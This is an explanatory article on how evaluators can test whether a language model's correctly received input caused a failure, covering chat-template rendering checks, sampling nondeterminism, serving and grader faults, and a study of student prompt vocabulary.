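# Testing whether a correctly received input caused a model's failure

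## Inputs, failures and causes

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and continues it. Developers evaluate a model by giving it an input and judging the output. When the output is bad, they usually want to know what in the input, if anything, caused it. The software between the person who writes an input and the model that processes it can drop a line or cut a document short, but this explanation is fairly easy to rule out. A rendering check can find such damage by comparing the input the model received with the input its developers intended. If the check finds none, the evaluator knows that the model received the intended input before it failed, but not whether that input caused the failure. Evaluators cannot determine the cause by reading the logs more closely.

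In an invented example, a company sells paper shredders and runs a support assistant built on a language model. The system prompt, a set of instructions the company places before every conversation, requires the assistant to warn customers to unplug the shredder before reaching into it. The company later adds the line "Keep replies under 50 words". An evaluator then runs the assistant 200 times on the same customer question about clearing a paper jam, and 60 of the replies omit the warning. According to the logs, the new line arrived intact in every run. The evaluator now wants to know whether that line caused the omissions.

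Nobody ran the test before the change, and the assistant may have left the warning out just as often then. The change could still be the cause, since a short reply has less room for a warning.

### From messages to tokens

The customer types a message and the company's engineers write the system prompt in a file, but the model processes both as part of a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library of model software, explains that a chat model, like any other language model of its type, only continues such a sequence. A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary. Each token corresponds to an integer, so the line about 50 words reaches the model as a handful of integers within a much longer sequence.

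A chat template turns the conversation into that sequence. The software starts with a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. The template joins them into one string and inserts special tokens, which mark where a message starts or ends and whose it is. Templates differ even between models that share a base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. The first expects a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the second expects a role marker before every message. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse. For many models, the template also adds a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the shredder company's model might write more of the customer's question instead of answering it.

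OpenAI's documentation of its message format uses the word "rendering" for formatting messages and turning them into tokens. The term is useful more broadly, for converting messages, tool descriptions and files into the exact tokens or pixels that the model processes. The software typically resizes images, and the model converts their pixels into numerical pieces that sit in the sequence next to the text. The same material can therefore reach the model in very different forms. For example, a browsing agent can receive a shop's web page as extracted page code or as a screenshot, and the screenshot usually takes fewer tokens, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

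In an evaluation, the harness is the software that renders the model's input, runs its tools and collects its output. Its settings can change the input without changing the wording of any question. For example, lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, a guide to a common benchmarking tool, describes an option that wraps each question in chat markers. By default, this option also turns any worked examples into alternating user and assistant turns and removes the space that would otherwise come before the answer. In a causal analysis, "the input" therefore has to mean the rendered sequence, which we call x from here on.

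### One input, many outputs

Given x, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and hands the longer sequence back to the model, which computes a fresh set of probabilities. This repeats until the draw produces a token that marks the end. If the output y consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, its probability is

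P(y | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

A model computes token probabilities deterministically, and chance enters only when a token is drawn, as Beckers explains in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. A token with probability 0.01 should turn up about 10,000 times in a million draws. Strictly, a computer draws with pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic procedure generates. Beckers argues for treating the draws as real chance anyway, because otherwise the answer to a "what if" question could depend on irrelevant details such as the time of day.

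A small difference early in a reply can lead to larger ones later. If the first token of a reply about the paper jam happens to be "Unplug", the reply has practically given the warning already. If the first token is "Open", the rest of the reply continues from that word and may never include the warning. Both replies come from the same x, so 140 replies can include the warning and 60 can omit it without any difference in the input.

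Developers can often adjust the amount of chance through a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software picks the most probable token each time, so the model behaves at least approximately like a function, with one output for each input. Some models don't offer this choice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related settings. When a model does have such settings, the description of the experiment should include them. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats the distribution of outcomes as dependent on the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the particular conditions under test. Beckers even treats one model under two different settings as effectively two models.

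### What counts as a failure

An output is text, plus any actions it triggered. It counts as a failure when a grader (a test, program or model) applies a rule that the output breaks. In the shredder example, the rule might be that a reply fails if it never tells the customer to unplug the machine before reaching inside.

The rule needs to be that precise because the count of 60 depends on it. A reply that says "make sure the shredder is off" fails under this rule, though a more lenient company might accept it. A program that searches for the word "unplug" would fail a reply that says "pull the plug out of the wall". Anthropic lists this brittleness as the typical weakness of graders written in code. Language models used as graders handle varied wording better but can give different verdicts on the same reply. By Anthropic's test, a task is good if two experts in the field, working independently,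 would reach the same verdict.

The rule should also be applied to the outcome of an agent's run. A run is a sequence of model decisions and tool results that ends in one outcome, which may not match what the agent wrote. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells a customer "Your flight has been booked", where the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A clear rule can still be a poor one. When Claude Opus 4.5 attempted a flight-booking task from a benchmark of customer service problems, it used a loophole in the airline's policy to find the user a better solution than the task's designers had foreseen, and the grader marked it as a failure. Searching the input for the cause of that "failure" would be pointless, because the fault was in the grading rule.

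Given a rule for deciding whether a run fails, let Y(x) be 1 if a run on input x fails and 0 if it does not. The failure rate of x is the probability that Y(x) = 1. The evaluator observed 60 failures in 200 runs, so the estimated failure rate is 30%.

### Cause as a comparison

The notation needs a second input before it can express anything about causes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the idea that most statisticians now use: the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Patients do better on a drug than on a placebo, or than on an older drug, and these are different effects. Write x′ for the alternative input. On a given occasion, the effect of x relative to x′ is

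Y(x) − Y(x′)

This value is 1 if the run fails with x but would not have failed with x′. It is 0 if the run would fail with both inputs or with neither, and −1 if the run succeeds with x but would have failed with x′.

The causal contrast is between two inputs, and the evaluator has to choose them. The obvious x′ for the shredder company is the old system prompt, without the new line. Another candidate is a system prompt with the line "Keep replies under 150 words". If any mention of a word limit, however generous, makes the assistant drop the warning, then the company's line causes omissions relative to the old prompt but not relative to the looser limit. Both answers are correct, so the question "Did the line cause the omissions?" is incomplete until the evaluator specifies what the prompt would have contained instead.

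After choosing x′, the evaluator faces what Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both Y(x) and Y(x′) on the same unit, where a unit is whatever the cause acts on. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one. For a language model, the unit is a single run on a single occasion. Beckers imagines asking a model for its favourite colour and getting "Blue". Someone could have asked for its favourite food instead, but nobody can go back to that occasion and do so.

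The natural reply is to ask the second question now. Holland uses a light switch to discuss when this approach works. Most people will say they know what the lamp does with the switch on and with it off, because they can try one and then the other. They assume that the lamp responds the same way at both times and that the first trial does not affect the second. If the lamp has been flickering for no apparent reason, the first assumption is in doubt.

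A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so it meets the assumption that earlier runs don't affect later ones, provided that the harness also starts afresh. But at ordinary temperatures it does not reliably meet the assumption that the same input always produces the same output. If a rerun on the changed input x′ includes the warning, this shows that x′ can produce the warning, but not that it would have done so on the occasion of the failure, because rerunning the original input x might also have produced the warning.

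Holland's other way round the problem is to give up on the single unit and compare averages. The average effect of x relative to x′ is

E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x′)]

where E stands for the average over all the runs that could occur. Since Y is always 0 or 1, each average is simply a failure rate. The evaluator can estimate one rate from some runs and the other from different runs, and never needs both outcomes on the same occasion.

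The runs have to be comparable. If the company had kept old transcripts, it could compare the omission rates before and after the change, but customers might have been asking easier questions before it. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem. People tend to write elaborate prompts for hard tasks, and hard tasks score low whatever the prompt, so a naive comparison makes elaborate prompts look harmful. An evaluator who sends the same customer message under both system prompts avoids this problem because she picks the inputs and only the line differs.

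### Two causal questions

The question "Did the line cause the omissions?" is still ambiguous. It could be about whether the line raises the failure rate, meaning that the rate is higher for x than for x′. It could also be about a single reply. For example, if run 17 omitted the warning, would that reply have included it without the line?

A court faced the same two questions in a lawsuit that Dawid and Musio (2021) describe in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. More than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. They had to show that the drug can cause diabetes, and that it had caused theirs. The court would consider the first claim only for the 80 mg dose, and it held that the women in the two individual cases singled out for closer attention could not establish the second. Statisticians call the first kind of question one about the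 effects of causes, and the second one about the causes of effects. Even a randomised trial, the strongest ordinary tool for causal questions, addresses the effects of causes, as *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out.

Philosophers often describe the split as one between general and singular causation, which is slightly misleading here. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) objects that this conflates two distinctions, and that a forward-looking question can concern a single individual. The failure-rate question in the shredder case is an example. It is about one exact input, with one customer message in it, and answering yes would not show that the line does harm when customers ask about something else. It differs from the question about run 17 because it concerns what the assistant will tend to do, rather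 than a reply that already exists.

Whether the line raises the failure rate and whether it caused a particular omission are separate questions. Even if the line does raise the rate, the assistant may sometimes omit the warning under the old prompt too. Some of the 60 omissions might then have happened anyway, and the transcripts don't show which ones. The line could also cause particular omissions without changing the failure rate. It might make the assistant drop the warning from some replies but prevent equally many omissions in others by leading it to put the warning first and skip the small talk.

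The relevant question depends on who is asking. The company needs the two failure rates to decide whether to keep the line. A customer who cut his hand after reading the reply in run 17 wants to know about that run in particular, and the best available answer for a single run is usually a range of probabilities.

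## What a check of the received input establishes and leaves open

A rendering check compares tokens with tokens. A log of the messages that the shredder company's software sent is not enough, because the template runs after they are sent. A copy of the final text is better but can still mislead, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, gives the word "HAVING" as an example. A model may write it as H followed by AVING, while a tokeniser that receives the finished word may split it into HAV and ING. Both look the same on a screen, but the model processes them as different integers.

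### Carrying out the check

The procedure has five steps.

1. Capture the token IDs that the model processed in the failed run. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return them alongside the reply, after any chat template has done its work.
2. Render the same messages and tool descriptions with the reference template, which is the one the model's developer publishes with the model, and convert the result to token IDs.
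3. Compare the two sequences position by position. Where they first differ, turn the surrounding tokens back into text and read it.
4. Turn the whole captured sequence back into text and read that too, even if the sequences match. Look for a document that stops early, a message without its role marker, a tool whose definition is missing, and a missing marker at the end to open the assistant's turn.
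5. Do the same for some successful runs.

An evaluator who did not record the tokens when the failure occurred can render the messages again. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* describes a way to do this without running the model. The new tokens may differ from the original ones if the template has changed since the failure.

The comparison itself can go wrong. Some templates, including those for Llama models, write a marker for the start of the text, and the tokeniser may add a second one. Chat Bricks' *Verification & correctness*, the guide to a library of chat templates, therefore recommends switching off the tokeniser's own markers before comparing. The library's developers require both the rendered text and the token IDs to match the official template's output exactly, with the text compared byte for byte. They test each template with and without a system prompt, with and without tools, and over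 several turns, because a template that is right for a single question can be wrong for a conversation that includes a tool call. They also point out that a slightly wrong template makes the model perform worse without causing a crash, so people blame something else.

Reading the text is a separate step because the reference template may itself leave something out. Qwen3's template, for example, removes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation whenever it renders a new turn. If an evaluator wanted the model to see that reasoning, the input would match the reference exactly and still not be what she intended.

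For an image, the evaluator captures the pixels after the software has resized them and compares them with the output of the developer's own image processing. Looking at the resized picture also helps, since small print may no longer be legible. If the evaluator can't access the processed image, testing the model's output can give indirect evidence. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the makers of the Kimi models, recommends a five-minute run of a text-reading benchmark to catch faults in how a service handles images.

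Many commercial services return only text, so the evaluator can't capture the tokens. She can still check the request she sent, but the service may alter it before the model receives it, and at least one service does so deliberately.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, has a reputation for good tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request for an action, such as a web search, and the harness carries it out. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's tool-calling test, a set of 4,000 requests, on vLLM. On Moonshot's own service, the model had made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. On vLLM, the software parsed only 218 of more than 1,200 potential calls.

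In most of the failures, the model had continued the conversation in plain text instead of attempting a tool call. The engineer rendered the messages outside vLLM with the model's own template function and sent the text to a part of vLLM that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. This was an input swap, a rerun that changes one stated part of the input and keeps the rest fixed. Without it, the engineer could have found a difference between the two prompts but would not have known that it mattered.

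The faulty prompt ended right after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the options that the function explicitly declares. Kimi's function did not declare the option that adds this marker but accepted it through a catch-all for undeclared options, so vLLM discarded the option without an error. Moonshot's team fixed this by declaring the option in the files it publishes with the model. The engineer also proposed a change to vLLM to prevent the problem in other models with the same catch-all.

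After that, some prompts were still wrong in conversations that already contained tool calls. An earlier message sometimes had empty text, which vLLM converted into a list with one empty item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt, brackets and quotation marks included. Moonshot's team changed the template to handle both formats. According to vLLM's *Online Serving*, vLLM tries to detect which format a template uses and converts messages to match. It logs the detected format, and users can override it.

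The third fault was in the software that reads the model's output. Kimi's tool calls are supposed to carry an identifier such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser looked for the full stop, didn't find one, and discarded an otherwise valid call. A check of the input can't detect this, because vLLM parses the output only after it has rendered the request and generated the tokens.

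But the input did contribute. Moonshot's team explained that the model tends to copy the format of identifiers from earlier in the conversation, some of which come from other systems. A rendering check would pass such a conversation because the evaluator meant to send the messages containing the odd identifiers. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming all earlier identifiers before the model receives them, and its team advised other services to do the same. The engineer also suggested a more tolerant parser. The two template fixes had already made the wrong identifiers much rarer.

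After Moonshot applied its fixes, the engineer reran the 4,000 requests. Valid tool calls rose from 218 to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the text. The rerun tested the fixes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

The rerun also produced more than 300 invalid tool calls. The engineer found that the model sometimes called a tool that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this by restricting the model to tokens that fit the available tools, and vLLM had no equivalent. The perfect record on Moonshot's service was therefore partly due to this constraint on the output, and correct rendering alone did not reproduce it.

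### The same line in every run

Like the engineer after the fixes, the shredder company's evaluator has an intact input and some runs that still fail. The line "Keep replies under 50 words" was in the input to all 200 replies, including the 140 that contain the warning. Its presence in the input to the 60 that omit the warning is therefore not strong evidence that it caused the omission, though it can look that way if she reads only those 60.

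| | Omitted the warning | Included the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the new line | 60 | 140 |
| Runs without it | 0 | 0 |

In probabilities,

P(line present | omission) = 60/60 = 1

P(line present | warning) = 140/140 = 1

Because the line was in every run, finding it in a failed run is no evidence of what effect it had. The company's name and the instruction to warn customers about unplugging the machine were also in every failed run. Anything that stays the same across all the runs will be present at every failure, whether it causes failures, prevents them or does nothing.

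The effect of the line relative to the old prompt is E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x′)], and the 200 runs estimate only the first term, at about 0.30. If the old prompt fails 5% of the time, the line adds 25 percentage points to the failure rate. If it fails 30% of the time, the line has no effect on the rate, and if it fails 60% of the time, the line lowers it by 30 points. The table is compatible with all three cases. Running the prompt with the line 20,000 times would estimate the first term very precisely but leave the second unknown.

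A rendering fault can also be present in every run, so the check should include successful runs. If an evaluator checks only the failures and finds a role marker missing from each one, the same marker may be missing from every successful run too.

### Other explanations for the omissions

Apart from the new line, the omissions could have any of these explanations:

- Another part of the input is responsible. The system prompt might also tell the assistant to answer only what the customer asked, or the customer might have mentioned clearing dozens of jams before.
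- The omissions are ordinary chance variation between identical requests.
- The serving system, meaning the machines and software that run the model, made errors while producing some of the replies.
- The harness used the wrong settings, or damaged the output. It might store only the first few sentences of each reply and lose a warning that came at the end.
- The grader counted acceptable replies as failures.
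- The model fails this task under any input, so no change to the prompt would have helped.

The 140 successes rule out the last of these for the shredder question, but it is a serious possibility when every run fails. The others can be true together, even if the line also has an effect. For example, the line might cause 20 of the omissions, the grader might wrongly count another 15, and the rest might occur under either prompt.

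### Faults in the serving system and harness

The formula for P(y | x) in the previous section describes a model that works as its developers intended. In practice, the probability of an output also depends on the machine that produces it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude models worse between August and early September of that year.

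The longest-lasting fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made these errors far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

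Suppose the shredder assistant omits the warning in 25% of runs on the right servers and 55% on the wrong ones. With 16% of requests going astray, the overall rate would be

0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 55% = 29.8%

An evaluator who tested the old prompt in July and the new one during that hour would see the failure rate rise by about 5 points, and would probably blame the new line. The logs would show the right text both times. The failures were also unevenly spread across users, because follow-up requests were likely to go to the same wrong server as the first. One person could get a long series of bad replies while a colleague with the same prompt got none.

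A different fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote to Claude in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some got code with obvious errors. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that had caused the fault.

The remaining fault affected the step that picks the next token. The software picks from only the more probable tokens, and it used a fast, approximate method to find them. Under some conditions, that method returned completely wrong results and could drop even the most probable token. In the shredder example, the model might have given "Unplug" the highest probability as the first word of its reply, and the software might then have removed it. Whether this happened depended on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together, what other operations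 had run just before, and whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic reports that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Lowering the temperature to 0 would not necessarily have avoided such trouble. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at that setting, when they should have picked it, and its engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed the fault it had masked in the approximate method.

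The two faults in token generation arose after the input had reached the model, so even a perfect rendering check would have missed them. Comparing token IDs would not have shown which server handled a request either. Anthropic's evaluations also failed to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. The company also struggled to trace users' complaints to a cause because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

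Wrong settings in a harness can cause similar failures even when the servers work correctly. When Moonshot investigated unexpected benchmark scores for a later model, K2 Thinking, it found that many came from people using the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's Kimi service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 for that model's reasoning mode and a fixed limit on how improbable a sampled token can be. Its published tests for other companies' services first check that they enforce such settings, and include long math problems that reveal errors short questions miss. When a model fails on only one company's servers, the cause may be neither its input nor its abilities.

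### Faults in the grader

A model can also do what the prompt says and fail. SWE-Bench Pro is a widely used benchmark of programming ability whose tasks come from the history of real software projects. A model has to change a project's code, and it succeeds if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

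OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks. It then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The reviewers looked closely only at flagged tasks, so they could not have found faults in the rest.

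Some coding tests require details that the task never mentions, so they reject code that works. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case where the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. An evaluator could confirm that the instructions arrived intact and then spend days rewording them instead of checking the test.

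Other tests are too lenient. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post about an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found this to be the most common problem. One task asks for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Such tests also matter for a causal analysis because they hide failures. If a change to the prompt makes a model skip the new feature, the measured failure rate will stay the same.

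The LessWrong post also describes a task with incorrect tests. A program called flipt needed an operator to check that a value is not in a list. Its developers first made the operator do the opposite and wrote tests to match. They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the original tests. One of these gives the value 3 and a list that doesn't contain it, and expects "false". Any model that implements the operator correctly will fail, however the evaluator words the request.

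By the time of OpenAI's audit, the best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed about 144, fewer than either group of reviewers judged broken. The failed tasks and the broken tasks are different sets, because a broken task with weak tests is easy to pass. Still, anyone investigating one of those failures should suspect the test early. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro to other developers.

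OpenAI found faults in the prompts as well as in the tests. Some prompts pointed models towards the wrong behaviour, and others left out a requirement that the hidden tests enforced and a model could not reasonably have guessed. In such cases it is fair to say that the input caused the failure, relative to a prompt that states the requirement. A rendering check would still pass, because the intended input also lacked the requirement.

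### When failures go together with a feature of the input

A feature present in every run is uninformative, so the evaluator may look for one that varies. She could collect many different prompts and see which features the failing ones share. This gives her a real association, but the feature may only accompany the cause of the failures. Research on programming students gives an example.

Beginners often struggle to get working code out of language models. Many students and teachers have blamed vocabulary, believing that a beginner who writes "word" where a programmer would write "string" confuses the model. Earlier research had found correlations between the technical terms in students' prompts and whether the prompts succeeded. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether vocabulary caused the failures.

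The study used 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote for problems from a set of 48. Each student had taken one programming course. For each problem, a student saw a few examples of what a function should do and described the function in words. A model called code-davinci-002 then wrote the code, and the platform tested it. If the code failed, the student could revise the description and try again.

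For the vocabulary experiment, the researchers took each student's first and last prompt on each problem, 953 in all. Two experts marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as strings, lists and loops. The researchers then replaced only the marked words for one concept at a time. In one example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". They tested 65 replacements, some more technical than the students' own words and some less, on three newer models, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model wrote 200 programs for each original and modified prompt, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

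If poor vocabulary were causing the failures, substituting the proper terms should have helped. The table shows, for some of the results, the factor by which a replacement multiplied the odds of success (the number of correct programs divided by the number of incorrect ones). A factor of 1 means no change. Lucchetti and colleagues estimated coefficients with a statistical model that allows for differences between prompts and between problems, and each factor in the table is eᵇ, where b is the coefficient. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

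| Concept | Replacement | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | "string" | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| String | "word" | 0.54* | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| String | "set of characters" | 0.25* | 0.33* | 0.01* |
| List | "list" | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.27* |
| List | "set" | 0.09* | 0.10* | 0.02* |
| Return | "return" | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.97* |
| Return | "print" | 0.06* | 0.06* | close to 0* |

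The proper terms made little difference to the Llama models. Some of the improper terms greatly reduced performance, but the most harmful ones changed the meaning of the request. In programming, a set is different from a list, and printing a result is different from returning it. A model that follows the altered instructions will write the wrong program, so these results don't show that it struggles with informal language. For 4 of the 14 groups of terms, no replacement made a statistically reliable difference to any of the models.

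Lucchetti and colleagues conclude that correcting the vocabulary produced no reliable gains. This is slightly too strong for GPT-4o mini, since their appendix lists gains for "list", "return" and several terms for converting one type of data into another. Some of these gains could be due to chance, because testing 65 replacements on three models makes 195 comparisons, and about ten would reach p < 0.05 even if no replacement had any effect. The averages also include prompts that already used the proper term, which the replacement left unchanged, so they may understate the benefit to students who had used the wrong one. Even so, the experiment gives little support to the idea that vocabulary explains most of the failures.

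The researchers' other explanation was that the prompts lacked information. For 33 of the problems, experts listed the facts, or "clues", that a good description would contain. A function that adds up a grocery bill, for instance, has to multiply each price by the quantity, apply the sales tax and round the total to two decimal places. Students' final prompts succeeded 90% of the time when they contained every clue and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. The gap persisted when the researchers gave the final prompts to newer models. The success rate was 50% with every clue and 14% with any missing for the smaller Llama model, 57% and 16% for the larger one, and 86% and 46% for GPT-4o.

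These differences are much larger than any the proper terms produced, but the evidence for them is weaker. The researchers compared prompts that students had written rather than adding or removing clues themselves, and a student who remembers every clue may also write more clearly in other ways. The correlation with vocabulary was misleading for the same reason. The experts had also drawn up the lists partly by looking at what successful prompts tended to contain, which makes some association between clues and success likely from the start.

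The students' revisions are more persuasive because they compare a prompt with an edited version of itself. The code generated from one student's description of the grocery function failed some of the tests. After the student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, the new code passed them all. Most students who attempted this problem succeeded after adding the same clue. Students whose edits went in circles, leading back to an earlier wrong result, eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Most of the edits in these circles only reworded existing text. However, the students chose their own edits, and the platform generated a new program after each one, so some of the successes that followed a new clue might also have happened if the old prompt had been run again.

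## How often the unchanged input fails

Anyone who edits a prompt after a failure can't tell whether the original would have worked on a second attempt. The first experiment is therefore to run the failed input again many times, unchanged, and count the failures. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) calls sampling a model's decision again from the same state a "null intervention", because only the random draw changes.

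The number of times the unchanged input fails affects how strong any later evidence is. If it fails in all of 50 reruns, a single success after an edit is hard to attribute to chance. If it fails in only 15 of them, the evaluator should expect a success after an edit even if the edit does nothing.

### One failure, one edit, one rerun

Suppose an engineer at the shredder company sees a reply without the warning. He deletes the line "Keep replies under 50 words", sends the same question again and gets a reply with the warning. This doesn't show that the line caused the omission, because the assistant might omit the warning 30% of the time whether or not the line is there. If so, the rerun would include the warning 70% of the time, and the engineer would usually blame the line wrongly.

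Even if deleting the line prevented every omission, one successful rerun would be weak evidence of that. The rerun would succeed 100% of the time, compared with 70% if the line did nothing, so success would be only 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as likely. An engineer who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the rerun should be about 59% confident afterwards that deleting the line prevents every omission.

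An engineer whose first edit doesn't work usually tries another. If the unchanged input fails 30% of the time and each edit is rerun once, the probability that at least one of three useless edits will seem to work is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%. The engineer then stops looking, and the prompt keeps an instruction that does nothing. The engineer may also discard a useful edit, because one that halves the failure rate to 15% still has a 15% chance of failing its only rerun.

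More reruns of the new prompt help, but how many the engineer needs depends on how often the old prompt fails, which he can't know until he has rerun it. If the old prompt fails 30% of the time, nine successes in a row with the new one would happen by luck only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). If the old prompt fails 5% of the time, it takes 59 successes in a row to be about as convincing.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

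Repeated runs are needed even at a temperature of 0. That setting removes the random draw of tokens, but the same request can still produce different replies.

Part of the reason is that computers round the numbers in a model to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model adds long lists of numbers to produce each token.

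Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the order varies during text generation because a server handles several users' requests together, in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service, although nothing they wrote leaks into it. Many engineers thought the order varied because the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times, but the paper argues that this is not what happens when a language model generates text. A graphics processor that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

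The resulting differences are usually tiny. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they matter when the top two tokens are almost tied, because a change in the last digit can then decide which one the software picks. That choice affects the rest of the reply.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model,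 generating 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds with the new routines and 26 seconds with the usual ones.

Replies with different text can have the same outcome. Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader that checks only this fact would pass all 1,000 replies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly found that agents that call tools were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, but less consistent in the details they passed to the tools. The variation in those details had no reliable connection with success.

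When the output is a single judgement, reruns at temperature 0 may almost always agree. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran 500 descriptions of emergency patients through Gemini 3 Flash twice, and the model changed its urgency rating for 0.4% of them. Changing the patient's gender and first name altered the rating in 11.7% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because the reruns and the main experiment used different companies' servers.

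Long agent runs vary much more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. At temperature 0, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. The spread between runs was always at least as large at temperature 0 as at the normal setting. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agents then followed different strategies.

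Lowering the temperature can also change the failure rate. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview in their own simple harness, the model solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0. If the shredder company's customers get replies at temperature 1, an evaluator who switches to 0 for convenience may investigate a different problem. With some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, she can't choose the temperature. Even on earlier Claude models, temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

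### What serving software now offers

Evaluators who run a model on their own servers can now remove this variation. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode that makes the output independent of the other requests in the batch. SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, has a similar mode, which is off by default according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each with a small Qwen3 model. One test produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every test produced a single output in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode slowed generation by 34% on average with two of the available attention routines.

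At higher temperatures, the evaluator also has to fix the random draws by supplying a seed, the number from which the software generates them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this from batch-invariant serving, which controls the arithmetic. The arithmetic still matters when tokens are drawn at random, because variations in it slightly shift the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these shifts were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

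Deterministic serving is useful for reproducing a particular bad reply, but the same seed gives the same reply every time, so 200 repetitions contain no more information than one. The evaluator needs many different seeds to estimate a failure rate. At temperature 0, each input has only one reply, so comparing the replies to two inputs gives the exact difference between them. But any edit to the input changes the arithmetic and can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, so she would also need to try edits that should not matter.

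### Cases selected because they failed

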